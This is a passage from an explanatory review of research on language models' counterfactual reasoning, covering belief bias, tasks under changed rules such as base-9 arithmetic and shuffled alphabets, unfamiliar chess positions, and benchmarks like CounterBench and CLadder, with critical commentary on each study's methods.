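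However, an article about an invented company contradicts nothing that the model has learned, so the drop in accuracy on fictitious texts may reflect unfamiliarity instead of conflict. Texts with only some details replaced are closer to the Paris question, because they make false statements about real things. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards a half, then partly recovered as the texts became wholly fictitious. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the wholly fictitious texts should have been the hardest, so this pattern suggests that contradiction also reduces accuracy.

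More reasoning did not close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest, but the difference between those losses was too small to be statistically reliable. The version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length was more accurate than the other version on both kinds of text, but it lost slightly more accuracy when the text was fictitious.

### Safe lava

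In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle game *Baba Is You* to study what they call semantic inertia, the tendency of learned associations, such as lava being dangerous, to override rules stated in the prompt. The game's rules are spelled out in blocks that the player can move. WALL IS STOP makes walls solid, but a player who pushes one of those blocks out of line can walk through them. With WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls.

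They first measured it without having the models play. In 45 situations they compared the probability that a model gave to the move required by the rules with the probability of the move that ordinary associations would suggest. The measure is

ΔP = P(move required by the rules) − P(move suggested by association)

so a negative value means that association won. With the rules described in English, ΔP fell as models grew. For Llama 3 it was −0.10 with 1 billion parameters (another word for weights) and −0.18 with 70 billion. For the Pythia models it fell from 0.16 to −0.11. When the researchers wrote the same rules as program code, the trend reversed, and the largest Llama model reached +0.29. Xu and colleagues argue that English words bring their associations with them, whereas a variable in a program means only what the program assigns to it. Code did not help every model, though. The smallest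 Pythia and Qwen models did better with English.

This result compares models by size, while the study of vegetarian cats compared them by how well they knew a particular fact. The two therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though the cat study found that models that knew a fact better were also better at overriding it. Larger models also did better when they actually played the game. On levels whose rules defied expectation, Qwen2.5 solved 2.2% with 7 billion parameters and 6.7% with 72 billion, or 6.7% and 20.0% when told to think step by step. Larger models may be more strongly influenced by learned associations and still be better at overriding them.

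Xu and colleagues compared listing moves with writing a program as ways to solve the level. They also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on pairs of examples that showed the same board under contradictory rules. The fine-tuned model turned the current rules into a program that predicts the result of each move, and a conventional search algorithm used the program to find a solution.

| Player | Levels with ordinary rules | Levels with rules that defy expectation |
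|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing moves | 57.8% | 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing moves | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71.1% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with search | 93.3% | 75.6% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% |

Claude and Gemini solved more than twice as many of the unusual levels when they wrote a program, but still fewer than half as many as they did ordinary ones. The fine-tuned model came close to human scores. Its lead over Claude doesn't show that it reasons better, because it had trained on about 600 pairs from the same benchmark and another program did the search. Training on the contradictory pairs did help, since the same model scored only 60.0% on the unusual levels with standard fine-tuning. On the boards in those pairs, a wall's appearance no longer predicted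 what walls do, so the model had to use the rule. Similarly, the small transformers in the invented world learned when to set aside a stored fact because their original training included many counterfactual examples.

### People have the same weakness

People also reason worse from premises they do not believe. Psychologists have known since the 1980s about belief bias, the influence of a conclusion's believability on whether people accept the argument for it. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models the same three kinds of problem. Both had little trouble with simple inferences from one sentence to another, whatever the content. Both did markedly better on syllogisms when the content supported the logic. Both did poorly on the hardest problem, the Wason selection task, in which one must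 choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken, but they did better when the rule made sense in everyday life. The journal version, by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), concludes that such effects are also connected to how people reason.

Some later models still have this problem. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested. *DERELAB* (2026) found a related tendency, keeping an earlier conclusion when new evidence goes against it, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering suppressed this tendency.

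People have an internal picture of how the world works, and they too stumble over valid arguments with absurd conclusions. A drop in accuracy on such arguments therefore cannot by itself show that a language model lacks a world model or does not reason. The bias is also somewhat sensible, because outside formal logic an absurd conclusion is a good reason to suspect one of the premises. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be unfair to criticise models for this bias, since everyday reasoning also involves drawing tentative conclusions from limited information.

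That defence is weaker when the prompt says to take the premises as given, as it did in Joishy and colleagues' tests. The effects are also not always the same size as in people. On the unusual levels of *Baba Is You*, people's success rate fell by 13 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 49 when it listed moves directly. In the Wason task, the models that Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested were generally more accurate than people but also more affected by content. Belief bias also accounts only for errors that agree with what a model has learned. It could explain why a model still places Paris in France, but not why a network would place the Eiffel Tower in Canada just after processing text about New York.

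## Familiar tasks under changed rules

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, the sum is 100. Seven and two make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Two, six and the carried 1 also make nine, so we write another 0 and carry 1 into a new column. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, perhaps slowly, but someone who has only memorized base-10 sums can't.

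In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used this difference to test language models. They took tasks that models did well, changed one default rule in each, and measured how far accuracy fell. These counterfactual variants test intervention, the level of Pearl's ladder on which planning mainly depends. The study first appeared in 2023 and its models are long out of date, but later researchers have adopted its method and face the same difficulties.

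### A task and its world

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w(x), which turns an input x into an output under a "world" w, meaning the conditions assumed in doing the task. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the base, so the input 27 + 62 gives 89 in the default world and 100 in a world that differs only in using base 9. Wu and colleagues keep the task the same and change w, whereas an ordinary test changes only the inputs.

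A model that has learned addition in general should do about equally well under familiar and changed rules, if the sums are equally hard. A large drop under the changed rules suggests that the model has learned something tied to the default world, meaning the conditions behind most examples of the task in its training text.

A model could also fail because it did not understand that the problem was in base 9. To rule this out, the researchers added a comprehension check, a much easier question that comes with the same description of the changed world and whose answer also changes. For addition, the check asks which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9. Half of the 200 numbers tested ended in the highest digit of the base and half ended in 0, so a model had to know both when to carry and when not to.

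The main test had 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. For the unusual bases, the researchers kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, so a model that added in base 10 would score zero.

### Eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues tested early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. GPT-4 generally performed best. The scores below come from prompting it to think step by step, except in the code-writing task.

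| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a Python program's output | Positions count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Write a Python program | Positions count from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% | None |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
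| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0% | 66.0 to 70.0% | 95.0 to 100% |
| Give objects' coordinates | Compass directions moved | 98.0% | 9.0 to 71.0% | 100% |
| Draw an object with code | Flipped or rotated | 86.0% | 47.0 to 52.0% | 87.0 to 99.0% |
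| Finger a guitar chord | Strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0 to 25.8% | 100% |
| Name a note in a well-known tune | Different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

Python normally counts positions in a list from 0, so position 1 holds the second item. Under the changed rule, counting starts from 1, as in some other programming languages. GPT-4 usually applied this rule correctly when asked for one letter of a short string, but it rarely did so throughout a whole program.

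The chess result is starker. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 could always say where the knights and bishops stood in the changed starting position, but it judged whether openings from there were legal hardly better than chance.

Performance fell less in logic, where a changed premise might state that corgis are reptiles. Wu and colleagues suspect that a shortcut helped. If the researchers had replaced "dogs" with "headphones" throughout a problem, a model could swap the original word back in and solve the sensible version. The task can also trigger belief bias, which people show too.

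The comprehension check matters most for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted only 10.6% of outputs under the new Python rule, but it also passed only 25.9% of the check. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about whether it could run a program under a rule it understood.

### Written working, examples and common exceptions

Asking models to write out their steps usually helped. It raised GPT-4's score from 21.0% to 61.0% on the altered card game and from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9, but lowered it from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8. Wu and colleagues suggest that such reversals may occur because the instruction leads a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one, or because the model has memorised answers that it cannot derive.

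Worked examples helped much more. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 48.1% in base 9, and with 16 it scored 88.4%. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. In base 11, a single example cut the score from 56.5% to 25.7%, but further examples raised it to 86.9%. The gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more would close the gap. Still, a few examples corrected most of GPT-4's original errors in base 9 without any change to its weights.

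GPT-4 also did better when the changed rule was a common one. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. It scored 71.0% when north and south changed places and 23.0% when east and west did, possibly because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best with the one that guitarists use most.

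### Is a lower score a sign of recitation?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied at least partly on procedures that work only under the default rule. They acknowledge that some variants may be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

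Exposure during training explains the results for different bases better than difficulty alone does. If longer answers were the problem, GPT-4 should have done worse in base 8 than in base 9, but it did much better.

Exposure to a task may teach a model a real procedure rather than a store of answers to look up. A model might, for example, learn to add with carrying at ten built into the method, which would let it solve sums it had never seen but fail in base 9. Some evidence suggests that models use some of the same skills under the usual and changed rules. GPT-4 did worse on four-digit sums than on two-digit sums in both bases, and across most tasks the models that did better under the usual rule also did better under the changed one. In one exception, when the compass was rotated 180 degrees, PaLM-2 placed 93.0% of its layouts correctly without written working, while GPT-4 placed only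 6.0% correctly.

People also have more practice in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to the changed rules given enough time, but they did not test people, so a drop in models' accuracy is hard to interpret as a difference between models and people. Research in the dispute about letter puzzles did test people. It also raised the possibility that models fail because of a separate weakness in some step that the changed rule requires.

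### Shuffled alphabets

If a b c changes to a b d, what should p q r change to? Most people answer p q s, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, without any training on the task, solved these and several other kinds of analogies at least as well as college students. They took this as evidence that a general capacity for analogy had emerged in large language models.

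Critics replied that the puzzles might resemble text in the training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet, listed the new order in the prompt, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same with shuffled letters. They also tried an alphabet of symbols, which was very hard for the GPT models but easy for people. These results suggest that the models had learned to work with the ordinary alphabet rather than to reason by analogy in general.

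In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that their original tests had included puzzles invented for the purpose, some with the digits 1 to 9 in unusual orders. They also proposed a different cause for the failures. One of the shuffled alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t. Suppose that q a h v changes to q a h m, where m comes two places after v in the new order. To change k w b f in the same way, a solver must find the letter two places after f, which is t. Webb and colleagues argue that this requires counting along a list to convert letters into positions, which language models do badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still miscount.

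To test this, they gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. GPT-4 used it mainly to look up positions in the alphabet, and its accuracy rose from significantly below that of the people in the study to about their level. It also performed almost identically on a freshly shuffled alphabet, so it had not memorised the published puzzles.

GPT-4 with code performed at roughly human level, but it still made 50 errors on 120 problems. Webb and colleagues traced 46% of these errors to valid rules other than the intended one, similar to the 39% rate among Lewis and Mitchell's human participants. In one puzzle, for example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

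The experiment does not isolate counting, however. GPT-4 could reason in writing as well as run code when it had the tool, but otherwise had to give only the answer. Written reasoning alone had nearly tripled GPT-4's score on the altered card game, so it may explain some of the improvement here. Counting may also not be separate from the skill under test. A person can solve the puzzle by running a finger along the printed alphabet, and using an unfamiliar order in this way is much of what the shuffled alphabet was meant to test.

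Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), including Mitchell, continued the dispute in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*. They gave simple letter puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine, and to four models, then repeated them in Greek letters and in a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
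| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the models did about as well as the children or better with the Latin alphabet, but every model did worse than the children with symbols. The children's scores did not fall with the switch to symbols.

Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. The answers help test the counting explanation. Llama had trouble with the symbols both here and in the analogies, as expected under that explanation. Claude 3.5 found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell by 22 points, so finding the right place in the list cannot have been its only problem.

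These results are also limited because Stevenson and colleagues capped the models' answers at ten tokens, which left no room for written working, while the children could look along the alphabet for as long as they liked. The models did get a solved example, which the people did not. The study shows that these models could not transfer the skill when they had to answer immediately, but not whether they could have done so with room for written working.

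### When a plus sign means multiply

Base 9 is both less familiar and more difficult than base 10, so it is hard to tell which difference lowers the score. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) holds the difficulty constant. The benchmark takes simple sums from a well-known set of school problems and applies one of nine altered rules. In some questions "+" means multiply. In others the solver must add 5 to every result, reverse the digits or write the answer in another base.

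In one version of the swapped-symbol task, the model saw examples in which familiar signs had exchanged meanings and had to infer what each one now meant. In a control version, meaningless capital letters stood in for the signs, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. The underlying sums were of the same kind. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% on the letters and 28.8% on the swapped signs. With 512 examples it scored 99.6% and 44.5%. Learning a new symbol was easy for this model, and the old meaning of "+" got in the way of learning a new one. (Researchers have made a similar change to planning problems by replacing meaningful names with random strings.)

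O'Brien and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer was the ordinary arithmetic answer, which cannot be determined from Wu and colleagues' accuracy scores. As the number of examples grew, Qwen2.5 72B gave such answers less often on most tasks, while its failed attempts to apply the new rule became more common. The models also did not treat the examples as mistakes. Qwen2.5 14B gave the ordinary answer to 14.5% of questions when 64 examples all followed one altered rule, but to 44.5% when each example followed a different rule, leaving nothing consistent to learn.

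Most models did better when the prompt stated the rule than when they had to find it.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | 512 examples, no rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

About 20% of the answers are the same under ordinary arithmetic, so these figures slightly overstate the models' ability. GPT-5, the only full-size reasoning model in the study, is the exception to the pattern. It discovered and applied the rules from examples alone in 87.7% of cases, so its errors with stated rules are unlikely to all come from an inability to follow them. The short descriptions may have left unclear some details that examples would settle.

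Ambiguity also affected the questions with few examples. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether wrong answers followed another rule that fitted everything the model had seen. Counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 points after a single example, but made almost no difference from 16 examples onwards. The letter puzzles were also ambiguous, so a strict answer key made some sensible answers look like failures.

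Qwen2.5 72B applied several other rules almost perfectly once it knew them, but changing the base remained hard. With the base stated and 512 examples, it still answered only 43.6% of these questions correctly, mostly because it had trouble carrying out the conversion. A low score in base 9 may therefore reflect both interference from base 10 and the difficulty of the task itself, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

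*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), treats models' tendency to stick to learned patterns as a fundamental failure that stems from their architecture and training. The architectural part of that claim looks too strong, at least for arithmetic, given GPT-5's results and GPT-4's rise from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 after 16 examples.

### Contrary rules after reinforcement learning

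Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards correct final answers, and under the usual rules a model can earn that reward without checking whether a formula holds. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how models trained this way perform when a formula changes. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on competition problems. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite a set of test problems, replacing a real mathematical rule in each with an invented one and working out the new solution.

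| Model | Ordinary problems | Problems with contrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 64.2% | 36.0% |

One problem redefines average speed as time divided by distance and says a car covers 120 kilometres in 2 hours. The model divided distance by time as usual and answered 60. In another, the number of divisors is found by adding one to each exponent in the prime factorisation, then summing the results instead of multiplying them. For 12 the results are 3 and 2, so the expected answer was 5, but the model multiplied them and answered 6, the true number of divisors.

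Chen and colleagues go further than the scores support when they take such cases as definitive evidence that the models match patterns and do not reason flexibly. The larger model followed the invented rule in about two cases out of five. The marking scheme accepted an answer only if it used that rule, so a model that always recited the real one would have scored close to zero.

Some of the marked errors are also debatable. One problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication, then asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. The answer key multiplies 3 by (0 − 2) and gets 3. The model treated 3x as a single quantity and got 1, as many readers would, since the problem shows no multiplication sign. In the speed problem, the key gives 1/60 km/h, although time divided by distance would be in hours per kilometre. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and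 judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, but these criteria did not cover whether the key's answers were right.

The experiment also does not show that reinforcement learning caused the drop, because Chen and colleagues do not report how the same models scored on the contrary rules before this training. The models might have been just as inflexible then, or more so.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

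Another way to separate general skill from familiarity is to keep the rules the same and make the situation unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with 1,500 chess positions. A third were familiar positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing 10 random moves for each side from the normal starting position. For the rest, the researchers placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. They asked each model for the best move and recorded how often it proposed an illegal one.

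| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Familiar positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% illegal | 8.2% illegal | 51.6% illegal |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% illegal | 17.0% illegal | 72.0% illegal |

A bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, so a player who knows the rules should be able to apply them in any position. Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models have not learned the rules in a general form. The rise also matters for planning, because a planner has to know which moves are available before it can work out where they lead.

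The scattered positions are harder in other ways, though. The side to move could be in check, which leaves few legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues accept that the groups differ in more than familiarity, and they did not test people on the same positions. They also gave the models every position in only one format, a line of code listing the pieces row by row. The study counted unreadable answers as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers, so part of Claude's total reflects how it formatted its replies.

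Reasoning improved play considerably. The researchers scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position according to a strong chess program, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, to 12 centipawns, and by 65% in scattered ones, to 299. It also made fewer illegal moves in every group.

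Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the relative improvement was smaller in the scattered positions, even though GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens there as in familiar ones. They suggest that written reasoning mainly helps a model use what it already knows. The figures can also be read more favourably, because play improved most in the scattered positions in absolute terms, by well over 500 centipawns per move, and a player working out an unfamiliar position from the rules would also be expected to need longer. Claude and Gemini took the test only at their lowest reasoning settings, so the study does not show how often they would break the rules after working through a position.

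## Working out what would have happened

To answer the questions about Paris or do the sums in base 9, the model didn't have to work out a hidden fact from what had happened, the way we did for the field that received 3 sacks of fertiliser.

Few tests of language models require abduction of this kind, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers who want answers they can check therefore tend to state every relevant value in the prompt. Vashishtha and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about computer programs, since they could leave one of a program's inputs out of the prompt and still find the right answer by running the program.

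### A program with a missing number

One problem uses a short Python function with two inputs, x and r. The prompt includes the code and the output for x = 10, which was 36, but not the value of r. The question is what the output could have been if x had been 8 and everything else had stayed the same.

The function keeps two running totals, both starting at 0, and runs a loop x times. On each pass, it adds r plus the number of completed passes to the first total, and twice the number of completed passes to the second. If the first total is now larger than the second, it subtracts 5 from the first. After the loop, it adds the two totals, divides by 5 and drops the remainder.

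1. *Abduction.* After 10 passes the second total is 90, whatever r is. An output of 36 means that the two totals add up to between 180 and 184, so the first must be between 90 and 94. The only whole number that fits is r = 9. The first total then gains 10 × 9 + 45 = 135 and loses 5 on each of the first nine passes, which leaves 90.
2. *Action.* Set x to 8 and keep r at 9.
3. *Prediction.* After 8 passes the second total is 56 and the first is 8 × 9 + 28 − 8 × 5 = 60. They add up to 116, so the output is 23.

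Sometimes the observation leaves more than one possibility. If the original output had been 35, r could have been 7 or 8, and the question would have had two correct answers, 22 and 21. Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately wrote functions with this property and compared each response with the full set of valid answers. Their stricter measure, exact match, gives credit only for a response that lists all the valid answers and no others.

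Every question also has a second version that gives the hidden number. This version needs much the same calculation but no abduction, so a model that solves it but fails the original probably mishandled the hidden number.

### How much the missing number matters

Reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the twins. Their exact-match scores on the original questions were lower and varied widely with the kind of program.

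| Model | Short "if" statements | Longer "if" statements | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.3% | 32.8% | 9.0% | 37.0% |

Vashishtha and colleagues' summary that reasoning models answer fewer than half of counterfactual questions correctly holds for o4-mini and QwQ-32B only on programs with three hidden numbers. With one hidden number, both models answered more than half correctly, and o4-mini answered about three-quarters or more. GPT-4o did much worse, especially on loops, where it scored 4.4% compared with o4-mini's 74.4%. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 10% on those programs but could score above 70% on the twins.

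The low scores in the last column may also have another cause. The paper's sample problem of this kind has unknown inputs r₁, r₂ and r₃. Much of its code has no effect on the result, and unless x equals r₁ the function comes down to

output = (x + r₁) × (r₁ + r₂ × r₃)

The output was 3,640 with x = 16, and the question is what it could have been with x = 18. Hidden values of 10, 10 and 13 fit the observation and give 3,920, while 19, 5 and 17 also fit and give 3,848. Several other combinations fit too. The prompt sets no limits on the hidden values, so it doesn't determine which of these answers the key includes. The twin has a single answer, so the gap on these programs may partly reflect an unclear question.

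The researchers also wrote word problems with a hidden cost. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the price of the food and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the question is what 11 would have cost. The discounted food comes to $350.88, so the fees must be $3, or 50 cents a tray, and 11 trays cost $648.78.

GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the word problems when the prompt stated the hidden amount and 68.6% when it did not. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 79.7% to 73.1%. These gaps are smaller than those on code. Some of the problems may not need abduction. In Ravi's case every cost is per tray, so dividing the total by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the right answer without working out the fee. A flat delivery charge would rule out this shortcut.

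### What training changed

Vashishtha and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to small Qwen2.5 models, using only programs with short "if" statements. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from a larger reasoning model's written reasoning on 5,500 problems. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own reasoning and received a reward when their final answers matched the key exactly. The exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

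| Training | Short "if" statements | Longer "if" statements | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 13.9% | 28.2% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 8.1% | 36.3% |

Both methods helped a lot on the kind of program used in training. Fine-tuning helped less as the programs became less familiar, and it made this model slightly worse on loops. It did not improve results on the word problems. Reinforcement learning improved the results in every column, including those for the word problems, although the models had trained only on code. On programs with three hidden numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as the model ten times its size without this training.

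The improvement on loops was still small in absolute terms, from 3.3% to 8.1%. According to the researchers' analysis of the written working, the models trained by reinforcement learning usually had the right plan for these problems but made mistakes in the calculation.

Reinforcement learning does not always work better than supervised fine-tuning. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on questions about networks of ten yes-or-no variables, with every probability stated in the prompt. Each counterfactual question gave one observation and one change, so the model had to update the probabilities of the hidden circumstances before working out the altered case. For models trained and tested on these questions, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning at every size from 3 to 32 billion parameters.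 On questions about association and intervention, it did better at 7 billion parameters and above.

Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' ability before training. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it teaches a model little if the model almost never succeeds. The fine-tuning also differed, since Lu and colleagues trained models to give the answer directly, while Vashishtha and colleagues trained them to imitate long written working. In both studies, reinforcement learning transferred better than fine-tuning to types of question that were not in the training data, at least for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

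### Which step fails

Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the models' failures to abduction. In their examples of failed solutions, one model writes "Assume r = 3" because the problem looks too complex, and continues from there. Another tries every value in turn, and another splits the problem into more and more cases. They had o4-mini rate each solution's plan and calculations separately, from 1 to 5. Among the standard Qwen2.5 models, larger ones calculated better but did not plan better. The 7-billion-parameter model received higher planning ratings than the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four kinds of program.

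These ratings are based on a narrow idea of a good plan. o4-mini was told to look for an equation that yields the hidden number, and to give the lowest rating to solutions that, for example, start by trying values. But trying values is a sensible way to do abduction in the loop problem above, because the number of times the function subtracts 5 depends on r. Some of the larger models may therefore have received lower ratings for using a method that works.

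Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, took a more direct approach and tested the parts of the task separately. They collected 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code, and gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, four jobs:

- pick out the variables, including any "mediator" through which the cause has its effect
- draw the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect
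- say which variable the question changes, and to what
- work out the new values of the mediator and the outcome

For each job, the researchers supplied the correct results of the earlier ones so that early mistakes would not carry over. The models drew the graph well, with F1 scores mostly above 90 out of 100. F1 penalises both missing and wrong items. The models also usually found the change, but they had more trouble with the last job, working out the outcome. GPT-5 scored 88.0 for outcomes on everyday what-if questions but 69.4 on a code-writing dataset, and Llama 4 Scout scored 63.5 and 39.2. Asking for step-by-step working raised the outcome scores of the models tested by 2 to 5 points.

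This locates the weakness in prediction, the last of Pearl's three steps, but the study could not have found a weakness in abduction because its method omits that step. In its main example, a student from a low-income family studies 5 hours a week without a tutor and scores 78 in an exam. The example's answer is that the student would have studied 9 hours and scored 85 with a tutor. The formula behind this answer uses only the family's income and the tutoring, so it ignores the 78 and everything else about the student. It would predict 85 for any low-income student with a tutor, including one who had scored 50 without one.

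Some of the errors are also debatable. For a runner who collapses during a marathon, Yang and colleagues expect dehydration as the mediator and count "overexertion" as a mistake, but a doctor might well accept either.

The two studies are compatible, because models can make mistakes both in inferring what is hidden and in then working out the results of a change. They are much better at reading the text to find how the variables are connected and what the question changes.

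### Tests with yes-or-no answers

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a formal test, also points to the prediction step. It contains 1,200 questions about chains of causes with invented names, so that stored knowledge could not help. A simple question says that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur without X. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

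With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 68.0%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. The researchers then prompted the models to extract the facts, infer the background, make the change, follow its effects and check the result, which raised GPT-4o's score to 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3's to 91.8%. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference took four hours to answer a sample of 200 questions and scored 97.75%. In an analysis of errors made with an earlier structured prompt, 86% occurred after the model had read the causal relationships correctly, while it was working out the consequences.

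Vashishtha and colleagues list CounterBench among the tests that give the model full information, so it mostly measures intervention. Its questions also rely on the convention that "X causes V1" means V1 never happens without X. The sentence doesn't strictly say that, so a model that takes it literally could have trouble answering many of the questions. A prompt that sets out the method may help partly by making the convention clear.

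Reports about newer models conflict. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that recent models did no better than chance on CounterBench. But Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report scores of 77 to 86% for six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Differences in prompting could explain the conflict, since changing only the prompt shifted GPT-4o's score by almost 37 points.

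CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder with program-generated yes-or-no questions. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes a version with 10,112 questions, of which 3,792 are counterfactual. It illustrates the style with the question of whether Bob, who got 85% on a test after drinking coffee, would have scored lower without it. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the original study reported scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

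Clarke and colleagues doubt that this rise reflects better causal reasoning. A model can answer many of CLadder's questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and noting whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it reached 87%. When they removed the background and causal structure that formal reasoning requires, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns in training, because copies of it have been public for years.

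The result could also come from reasonable guessing. If a question gives two probabilities and no information about other causes, a model could reasonably compare them without having seen CLadder before. Either way, a high score on CLadder is weak evidence that a model can do the formal calculation.

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, compared models' answers with a quantity from the top of Pearl's ladder. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a cause would have produced an effect in cases where neither occurred:

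PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

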